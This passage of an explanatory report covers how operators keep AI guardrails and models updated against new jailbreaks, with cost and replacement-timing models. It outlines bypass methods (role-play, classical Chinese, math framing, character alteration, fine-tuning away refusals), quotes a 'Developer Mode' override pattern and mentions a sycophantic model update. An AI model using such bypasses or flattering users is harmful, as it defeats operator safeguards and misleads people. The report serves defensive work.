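The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when the guardrail misses harmful prompts and when it blocks harmless ones:

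F1 = 100 × 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + wrongly blocked)

The system deploys a version of the filter if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If a version scores below 90, the system generates new examples. In the remaining cases, it adds a stage of reinforcement learning that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. After two failed attempts, people take over.

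The rebalancing step corrects for a guardrail's tendency to err in one direction on an unfamiliar threat. Sangfor's original version missed 57% of the harmful gambling prompts in the test. On role-play prompts, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. Keeping only the difficult examples lowered the final scores by about nine points on both threats. Training seems to require some easy examples from the side the guardrail already handled well to keep it from overcorrecting.

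Ming and colleagues report six rounds, chosen as representative of the 15 threats that arose between April and June.

| New version | What triggered the round | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Harmful requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| v2 | False claims about which country a territory belongs to | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| v3 | Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| v4 | Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 |
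| v5 | Harmful requests framed as role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| v6 | Harmful requests written as mathematics | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Regressions were small on Sangfor's own tests, where scores on threats already covered never fell by more than a point from one version to the next, but they were larger on some outside tests. In the gambling round, the score on OpenAI's public moderation benchmark fell from 77.8 to 73.8, then recovered to 77.0 in the next round. On classical-Chinese attacks reproduced from a published method, the score fell from 97.3 with v3 to 93.1 with v5. The deployment rule compares each version only with the one before, so it could allow a slow decline. A guardrail that lost two points on an old threat in every round would pass each time but be 12 points worse after six rounds.

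A normal round takes about 16 hours: 2 hours of staff time, 5 to generate the examples, 3 to check them and 6 to train on eight H100 graphics processors. The reinforcement learning stage, which v1 and v5 needed, adds about 8 hours. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. The automated system closed 14 of the 15 threats. People took over the other, an attack in a language that the example-writing models handled poorly.

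The 16 hours don't include the time it takes to notice the threat or any wait for release review. The tests used recorded traffic and published attack methods, not adaptive attacks on v6.

### Updates in the style of antivirus software

Even 16 hours can be too long if an attack is spreading. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the networking company Cisco treats new attacks on language models much as antivirus companies treat new malware. A program collects research papers and security reports every night and ranks the attacks in them. Analysts then review the most urgent ones.

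An analyst can respond to an attack with recognisable wording by writing a signature, a rule that blocks text matching a pattern. For example, a signature might block any prompt that contains both "Developer Mode enabled" and an order to ignore earlier instructions. A signature needs no training, and the team can run it over stored prompts to see which ones it would block. But an attacker may get past it by rewording the prompt.

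Signatures protect customers while Cisco retrains its detection models, which can recognise reworded versions of an attack. Releasing a new model takes days to weeks because it might start blocking prompts that customers rely on. Cisco first runs it in shadow mode, where it scores traffic without blocking anything, and then moves customers over gradually. The old version stays available in case something goes wrong. Swanda and colleagues report no detection rates, so their paper is better evidence of how a company can organise updates than of how many attacks the updates stop.

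### Speed, cost and false alarms

| Approach | Time to update | Main cost | Reported false alarms | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-labelling (Piet and colleagues) | Weekly | A month of labels, then regular retraining | 0.1% of ordinary prompts | New attacks that resemble old ones |
| Generated examples (Ming and colleagues) | 16 to 24 hours | 2 hours of staff time and eight processors | 1.5% for gambling, 1.7% for role-play | At least 30 examples of the failure |
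| Signatures (Swanda and colleagues) | Not stated, but without retraining | Analysts' time | Not stated | Recognisable wording |
| New detection models (Swanda and colleagues) | Days to weeks for release | Retraining and staged testing | Not stated | Collected or generated examples |

The false alarm rates aren't comparable, because Sangfor's tests include harmless prompts that its guardrail had wrongly blocked or that staff wrote to be difficult. Even a 0.1% rate can produce many false alarms in a busy service. If 1,000 out of a million prompts were jailbreaks, a detector like that of Piet and colleagues would catch 997 of them and wrongly flag 999 ordinary prompts, so about half its alarms would be false. Some operators accept more false alarms where the stakes are high. Anthropic, for example, gave the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model a wider safety margin than those on its other models.

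All these systems need some sign that an attack exists. Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail that retrains itself when prompts look unusual. It scored only 18.8 on the false territorial claims, which look like ordinary sentences and so never triggered an update. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches for newly published attacks on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, so it can't help against an attack until someone publishes it. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guardrail against a program that keeps developing new jailbreaks. The guardrail caught 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine benchmarks, but this approach is still limited by what the program can invent.

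### What a new filter leaves unrepaired

A filter is easier to replace than a main model, but it adds computation to every request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier set of Anthropic's filters increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The newer system adds much less computation. A main model trained to resist the same attacks would add none, though it might also refuse some harmless requests.

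The more serious drawback is that the main model remains as vulnerable as before. Anthropic reports that its first generation of these filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but this protection only applies when people use the model through the filters. The old attacks work again if a developer connects an internal tool directly to the model and forgets the filter, or if someone obtains the model's parameters and runs it alone.

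An attacker can also try to get past the filter while it is in place. A small filter has to recognise a harmful request in every language, code and disguise that the much larger model can understand. Sangfor's trouble with classical Chinese and mathematical notation shows how easily a filter can fail to do this. Swanda and colleagues cite tests in which altering the characters in a prompt got past well-known guardrails up to 100% of the time.

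Two separate defences still have an advantage over one. SecurityWeek reports Anthropic's argument that someone who overcomes Fable 5's own refusals has not disabled the safeguards outside the model. Likewise, a model that refuses well still offers some protection when the filter misses an attack. An operator who relies on the filter and never repairs the model loses that protection.

### Buying time for the next checkpoint

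The best reply to these objections is that the filter can be temporary. Like the warning Google added to Gemini's prompt, it can reduce the harm while the developer trains and tests a new checkpoint.

Suppose people use a new jailbreak successfully 100 times a day, the operator notices after 2 days, and a repaired checkpoint takes another 30. Without a filter, the jailbreak succeeds 3,200 times. If the operator updates a filter within 16 hours of noticing and it then stops 95% of attempts, the total is about 410. Early detection matters because if the operator takes 20 days to notice, the total with the filter rises to about 2,200. These figures are invented, and the totals hold only if attackers don't change the jailbreak.

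Anthropic seems to have used a filter in this way in 2026. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), the company suspended Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way round its safeguards. It then restored the model with a new filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to exploit that weakness.

A temporary fix can also be a small addition to the model's input. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) designed the safety add-on in *Patching LLMs Like Software* for the gap between major releases, which they say typically come once or twice a year. It is a short sequence of trained numbers placed before each prompt, and for Llama 2 7B it adds only 0.003% to the number of parameters. The supplier can send it to customers without sending a new model, but a customer who leaves it out still has the old weakness.

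Peng and colleagues explain that fast updates work well as a stopgap if each failure does little harm and the operator can spot an attack before it does much damage, as with most spam or insults. They may be inadequate if one answer could directly cause serious harm, because the operator can train the filter on an attack only after the attack has succeeded. In that case, the operator may have to suspend the model or the affected feature until a repair is ready.

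The examples collected for the filter can also help repair the main model. Sangfor's harmful and harmless prompts, for instance, could become training data for the next checkpoint once someone adds correct responses. The developer should test that checkpoint with the filter switched off, because a blocked attack doesn't show whether the model itself has improved if the filter is on.

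## Organisations that cannot retrain often

A filter can hold off an attack while a developer prepares the next checkpoint, but many organisations have no new checkpoint coming. A company that rents a model from OpenAI can't retrain it, and the maker of a medical device may need a regulator's permission to change its model. How often an organisation should replace its model depends largely on the cost of replacing it, and training may be only a small part of that cost.

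### What a replacement costs

Someone first has to find the attack. Large developers search for attacks automatically, but a small company may learn of a weakness only when a customer complains.

Organisations also need data to retrain. Repairing a model requires examples of the attack, and training one from scratch also requires a full training set. Ding and colleagues note that specialists have to curate medical images and someone has to remove the patients' details to comply with privacy rules. Data for content moderation can be just as hard to obtain, because the pictures may show extreme violence or child abuse, and people have to look at them to label them.

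The computing time needed to train a new model depends on the training method. Chang and colleagues put pretraining a model with 7 billion parameters at about 15,000 hours on an A100 processor. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the same parameters but uses far less text. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so we can estimate that fine-tuning on a thousandth as much would take about 15 hours.

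The cheapest option is to train an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Arif and colleagues timed three adapters that made Llama 2 7B's writing less toxic. Two used LoRA, which adds small matrices inside the model's layers. The third was their own patch, a short sequence of trained numbers placed before each prompt.

| Adapter | Parameters trained | Training time | Overhead in use | Cut in toxicity |
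|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger LoRA | 40 million (0.59%) | 2.3 hours | 24% | 73% |
| Smallest LoRA | 2.5 million (0.04%) | 2.0 hours | 22.5% | 69% |
| Patch | 0.2 million (0.003%) | 1.7 hours | 2.5% | 69% |

Training 200 times fewer parameters saved only about a quarter of the time, presumably because every example must still pass through the whole model. If a processor-hour costs $2 and the adapter is trained on one processor, pretraining would cost about $30,000, full fine-tuning $30 and an adapter $4. The largest commercial models cost far more to train.

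Testing can easily cost more than the cheaper kinds of training. Suppose an operator has 1,000 saved attacks and replays each one 150 times, to catch those that work only occasionally. The operator has to run the model 150,000 times for every new checkpoint. If an automated judge can't settle 1% of the answers, and people spend a minute on each of those, the review takes 25 hours.

In some industries a regulator must also approve the change. Finally, everyone who built a product on the old model has to re-test that product on the new one. If a company runs 20 applications on one model and each takes two working days to re-test, a replacement takes 40 working days of testing, even if the developer trained the new checkpoint in two hours.

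### A simple timing model

These costs can go into a simple calculation of how often to replace a model. All its figures are illustrative.

Suppose each replacement costs C dollars, and the flaws that attackers find each day add l dollars to the daily loss until the operator closes them. With l = $40, an operator who has gone ten days without a replacement is losing $400 a day. If every replacement closes all the known flaws, the daily loss climbs from zero to lT over an interval of T days and averages half of that. The average daily cost is therefore

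C/T + lT/2

Replacing the model more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2C/l)

With l = $40, the best interval is 32 days if a replacement costs $20,000 and 316 days if it costs $2 million. A hundredfold rise in cost lengthens the interval only tenfold, because losses grow while the operator waits.

Replacements seldom close everything. Suppose each one closes a known flaw with probability q, and a flaw that survives has the same chance of closing next time. Surviving flaws pile up until each replacement closes as many as attackers found since the last one. At that point the average daily cost is

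C/T + lT(1/q − 1/2)

and the best interval is

T = √(C / (l(1/q − 1/2)))

| Cost of a replacement | Known flaws closed each time | Best interval | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | All | 32 days | $1,265 |
| $20,000 | Half | 18 days | $2,191 |
| $2 million | All | 316 days | $12,649 |
| $2 million | Half | 183 days | $21,909 |

If each replacement closes only half the flaws, the total cost rises by 73%. More frequent replacement also becomes worthwhile, because each new checkpoint is another chance to close the remaining flaws.

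That result depends on which flaws survive replacement. Suppose instead that half of all flaws come from pretraining, and no replacement built on the same pretrained model ever closes them. Their cost grows whatever the operator does, so only the other half should affect the schedule. Putting l = $20 into the first formula gives 45 days instead of 18. An operator who knows only that half the old attacks still work can't tell which interval is right. Checking whether the same attacks survive every replacement would help.

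The model also assumes that attackers find flaws at a steady rate, that the operator knows about them and that replacements introduce no new ones. If each replacement introduced about the same number of new flaws, the daily cost would rise but the best interval would stay the same. The interval also cannot be shorter than the time needed to build and test the next model, which is also a limit for Morphence's pools.

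Delay in releasing fixes matters more than the choice of replacement interval. If an operator takes D days to release a fix after discovering a flaw, it always carries D days' worth of unfixed flaws, which adds l × D to the daily loss. A 30-day delay adds $1,200 a day, nearly doubling the cost in the table's first row, while replacing the model every 64 days instead of every 32 adds only 25%. An operator with a slow release process should probably speed it up before adjusting the schedule.

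### When the operator can't see the compromise

Someone who has copied a model's parameters or found a private jailbreak has no reason to announce it, so an operator may have to replace a model without knowing whether anyone has broken it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem for passwords, cryptographic keys and servers as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource. Either player can seize it at any moment for a fixed cost, but players learn who held it only when they move. A player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving.

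If both players move at regular intervals, starting at a random time, the player whose moves cost more scores zero at equilibrium. A defender whose moves cost much less than the attacker's can move so often that the attacker is better off not playing. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend making resets cheap, for example by running servers as virtual machines that staff can rebuild from a clean copy.

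Replacing a language model rarely meets that condition. REPRO, the automated jailbreak search, typically needed only 24 queries to break a model, while a replacement may cost thousands of dollars. Also, a move in the basic game always restores the defender's control, but an old jailbreak may still work on a new checkpoint. Van Dijk and colleagues sketch a variant that is closer to model replacement. The defender can patch a machine with little effort or reinstall its software with more, and the patch fails if the attacker used an unpublished flaw.

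The game is more useful for deciding when to reset. A fixed schedule works well against an attacker who learns nothing during play, but badly against one who finds out when the last reset happened. If resets come every 30 days and breaking in takes one day, that attacker can hold the system for 29 days out of 30. Random intervals prevent such planning if a reset is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. In experiments, adding a fixed wait before each random interval worked even better.

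These results support Rashid and Such's advice to replace models at random times, but only if it is hard for attackers to check whether the model has changed. Someone who has stolen a password can check that it still works by trying to log in, and van Dijk and colleagues treat this as an extra move available to the attacker. A jailbreaker can likewise send an old prompt every morning. Random timing then helps the defender little, and most of the protection comes from the time it takes to find a new attack.

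### A customer of a hosted model

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of language models that companies offer as cloud services. The provider usually controls the model, the computers that run it and the interface, so only the provider can issue a new checkpoint. The customer controls only what surrounds the model, such as the instructions, the documents it reads and the tools it can use.

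Customers may be able to decide when to accept a new version by pinning, which means requesting a particular dated version instead of the provider's latest. Pinning keeps behaviour they have already tested, along with every weakness the provider has fixed since. Customers who use an undated name get fixes and regressions on the provider's schedule, as developers using "gpt-3.5-turbo" did in February 2024. Pinning can delay the change only until the provider retires the old version.

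For customers who have pinned a model version, the main delay in switching to a new one is their own re-testing. They can shorten it by running both versions on recorded requests and saved attacks, and switching once the new one passes. The tests are worthwhile because newer versions are not always safer, as with the April 2024 version of GPT-4.

A customer also can't be sure which model is answering, especially when buying through a reseller, who may falsely claim to pass requests to a well-known model. Zhou and colleagues use "service integrity" to mean that the customer gets outputs close to those of the contracted model at the published price. They examined cryptographic and hardware protections against the provider, but a customer acting alone can't adopt any of them. Sending the same test prompts every day may reveal a change, but it doesn't prove which model is in service, or whether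 a fix is in the checkpoint or in a filter in front of it.

### A firm running its own copy of an open-weight model

Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A firm that fine-tunes one on its own documents can issue its own fixes, but it usually depends on the original developer for deeper repairs. When the developer releases a better base model, the firm has to repeat its fine-tuning or transfer its old changes to the new model. It then has to check that the developer's repair is still there, since even harmless fine-tuning can remove safety training.

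Delays add up when several organisations stand between the developer and the user. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that open models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. Suppose one company compresses a model, another adapts it for legal work and a law firm installs it. If each takes 30 days to apply the developer's fix, it reaches the law firm's users 90 days late. With l = $40, that delay costs $3,600 a day. Every extra stage also gives someone another chance to plant a backdoor and makes it harder to work out who is responsible.

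The developer can't force anyone in this chain to update. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update for everyone because the model ran on its own servers. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A developer can delete the original files and publish a repaired version, but existing copies keep working. Their owners can share them, and the developer can't reliably find them.

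How much this matters depends on the attack. In an indirect prompt injection, the firm running the model is usually the victim, so it has a reason to install the fix. Someone who wants help with a crime will keep the vulnerable version. They don't need a jailbreak, because they can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it and switch off any filter that came with it. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

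Because a recall is impossible, the developer's best chance to act is before release. Casper and colleagues discuss one approach, staged deployment, in which a developer first gives people limited access, watches for unexpected uses and can still change the safeguards or the release plan.

### A maker of regulated medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time, expects it to stay largely the same and generally requires another submission when it needs to change. If a hospital finds an attack on such a device, only the manufacturer can issue a new version, and the FDA's review may delay it.

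Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

- **The planned changes**, in specific terms.
- **The protocol** for making and testing each change, including the results it must achieve.
- **The impact assessment**, which covers the benefits and risks and how the maker will reduce the risks.

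The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version of the guidance, recommends the same three. For example, the maker of a program that examines photographs of skin lesions might plan to retrain it every year on new photographs and release the result only if it still detects 95% of melanomas.

If a change is in the authorised plan and passes the planned tests, the manufacturer can document and release it without a new submission. If the change is in the plan but fails a test, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission to release it. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which for many devices require a submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer who departs from the plan risks having the product seized.

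Security repairs are hard to plan for under this system, because a maker can't describe an attack that nobody has found yet. The skin-lesion company might propose a type of change, such as retraining on any newly discovered doctored images, with a limit on how much accuracy the program may lose. Such an open-ended plan would need the FDA's approval, and the agency encourages makers to discuss proposals before submitting them. Without a suitable plan, even a change meant only to improve security could need review, because the rule concerns the change's possible effects. Adversarial training often makes an image classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and in a diagnostic program that could mean missed cancers.

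Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Manufacturers of the other 751 can still make minor changes without a submission and ask for review of larger ones. But during a review, hospitals have to keep using the vulnerable version, restrict who can send it images or stop using it.

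### A small developer

A small company might train an image classifier for health insurers. Ding and colleagues explain that some doctors deliberately misdiagnose patients and prescribe unnecessary treatment, so insurers use classifiers to check diagnoses against medical images. A dishonest doctor therefore has good reason to submit an image altered to fool the classifier.

The company owns the model and can release a new one whenever it likes, but it has difficulty finding out when it needs to. It may have nobody searching for attacks, though Ding and colleagues point out that a classifier is rarely used alone, so its mistakes tend to cause errors elsewhere that investigators can trace back to it. Here, an insurer's auditors might notice that one clinic's claims almost always pass. Until then, the doctor can keep submitting altered images. Even after the company releases a new model, any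 insurer that hasn't installed it stays exposed.

The company may also replace its model too rarely because its customers bear most of the loss. If the flaws found each day add $40 to the daily loss but only $10 of that falls on the company, the best interval under the timing model is 63 days for the company alone and 32 days for the company and its customers together. A contract that makes the company pay for fraud its classifier misses would bring the company's best interval closer to 32 days.

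### Passing robustness from one model to the next

A small developer might replace its model more often if it didn't have to pay for robust training every time. IBM Research's *Improving the efficiency of adversarial robustness defenses* describes how hard it is to persuade developers to accept even a fivefold increase in training time, especially when they have to repeat the training for every new version.

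IBM worked with researchers at Stony Brook University on this problem for randomised smoothing, a defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the winning answer leads by enough, with high probability no change to the image below a certain size can alter the result. That size is the image's certified radius, and a larger one means stronger protection. Classifiers need special training to do this well. SmoothMix, the best method at the time, took about 5 times as long as ordinary training on one network, and another method took 46 times as long.

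Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, do the computationally intensive training once, on a "teacher" model. They then train each later "student" model to give the same probabilities as the teacher on the same noisy images. The table compares the two approaches for three newer network designs on CIFAR-10.

| New design | SmoothMix training | Transfer training | Average radius, SmoothMix | Average radius, transfer |
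|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 45.2 hours | 4.8 hours | 0.516 | 0.558 |
| DLA | 35.6 hours | 3.5 hours | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| RegNetX | 15.4 hours | 3.4 hours | 0.538 | 0.564 |

Transfer cut the total from 96.2 hours to 11.7, a saving of 88%, and the students were slightly more robust. The 11.7 hours exclude the 19 hours spent training the teacher. Including them reduces the saving to 68%, though the teacher's training time matters less with each further generation. Robustness also persisted over three generations when each student became the next one's teacher.

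On the larger ImageNet collection, the students were about as robust as their teachers, but their average radii were 12% to 17% smaller than those of networks of the same design that received the full training directly. The teachers were smaller networks, which probably limited the students' robustness. A developer who wants the strongest protection may therefore need to repeat the full training from time to time.

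The method also reduces variation between models, because the student learns to imitate the teacher. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transferred better between language models after they trained one to imitate the other. Doctored images whose changes exceed the certified radius might also transfer better from teacher to student, but Vaishnavi and colleagues did not test this. The method therefore seems useful for preserving a repair with less computation, but unlikely to make old attacks fail.

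It is also limited to images and small changes, so it doesn't help with jailbreaks. Cheaper training changes the schedule much only if training is a large part of C. An eightfold saving shortens the best interval from 32 days to 11 if training is all of C, but only to 30 if training is a tenth of it.

### Small patches and narrower permissions

For a language model that the organisation runs itself, an adapter is the nearest equivalent. Arif and colleagues' patch needs only written answers from a safer model to learn from, and that model can come from a different family, so a small firm could use a hosted model as the reference if the provider's terms allow it. Customers of a hosted model usually can't install a patch like this on it, because the patch isn't text that can be added to a prompt.

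Patches become harder to manage as they accumulate. Arif and colleagues trained one patch to reduce toxic writing in Llama 2 7B and another to reduce gender bias, then tried to combine them. The toxicity patch alone cut the toxic rate on difficult prompts from 100% to 43%. Averaging the two patches returned the rate to 100%, and training the second patch to work alongside the first gave 83%. The best combined result, 58%, came from training the first patch further on the second problem while mixing in examples of the first. The 83% result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that simply joining patches end to end can cover several risks. An organisation that fixes one flaw a month this way should expect to keep its old training examples and re-test every earlier fix.

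An organisation can narrow a model's permissions without retraining it. The limits have to be in the software around the model, because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Even a customer of a hosted model controls that software. For example, an assistant with no tool for sending email can't email a passport number to a stranger, whichever checkpoint is in service.

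In the timing model, narrower permissions reduce l. If removing the email tool prevents three-quarters of the losses, l falls from $40 to $10, the best interval doubles to 63 days and the average daily cost halves. A filter that stops three-quarters of the losses has the same effect, but only until attackers find a way past it. Narrower permissions also make the assistant less useful, since some customers bought it to send email. An injection can still distort the assistant's answers, which was the more successful kind of attack on GPT-5.5 in the BrowseSafe++ tests.

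### Retiring the model

If none of this is enough, the organisation can withdraw the model. As a rough test, the timing model puts the cost of even the best schedule at about $12,600 a day when a replacement costs $2 million and closes every known flaw. A service worth less than that to the people who run and use it isn't worth keeping, unless narrower permissions or a filter can reduce the losses.

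A planned retirement date also changes whether one last replacement makes sense. Suppose a model has just had all its known flaws closed and will stay in service for another H days. Replacing it halfway through halves the remaining losses and saves lH²/4, so it is worth the cost only if

H > 2√(C/l)

With l = $40, that is 45 days for a $20,000 replacement and 447 days for a $2 million one. In the second case, an operator who plans to retire the model within a year should spend the money on limiting what the model can do rather than on replacing it.

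These sums include only the losses that attackers cause. If a hospital withdraws a vulnerable but accurate diagnostic program, it may miss diseases that the program would have caught. A hospital that has seen no attacks might reasonably keep the program running, with a doctor checking its answers, while the manufacturer seeks approval for a repair.
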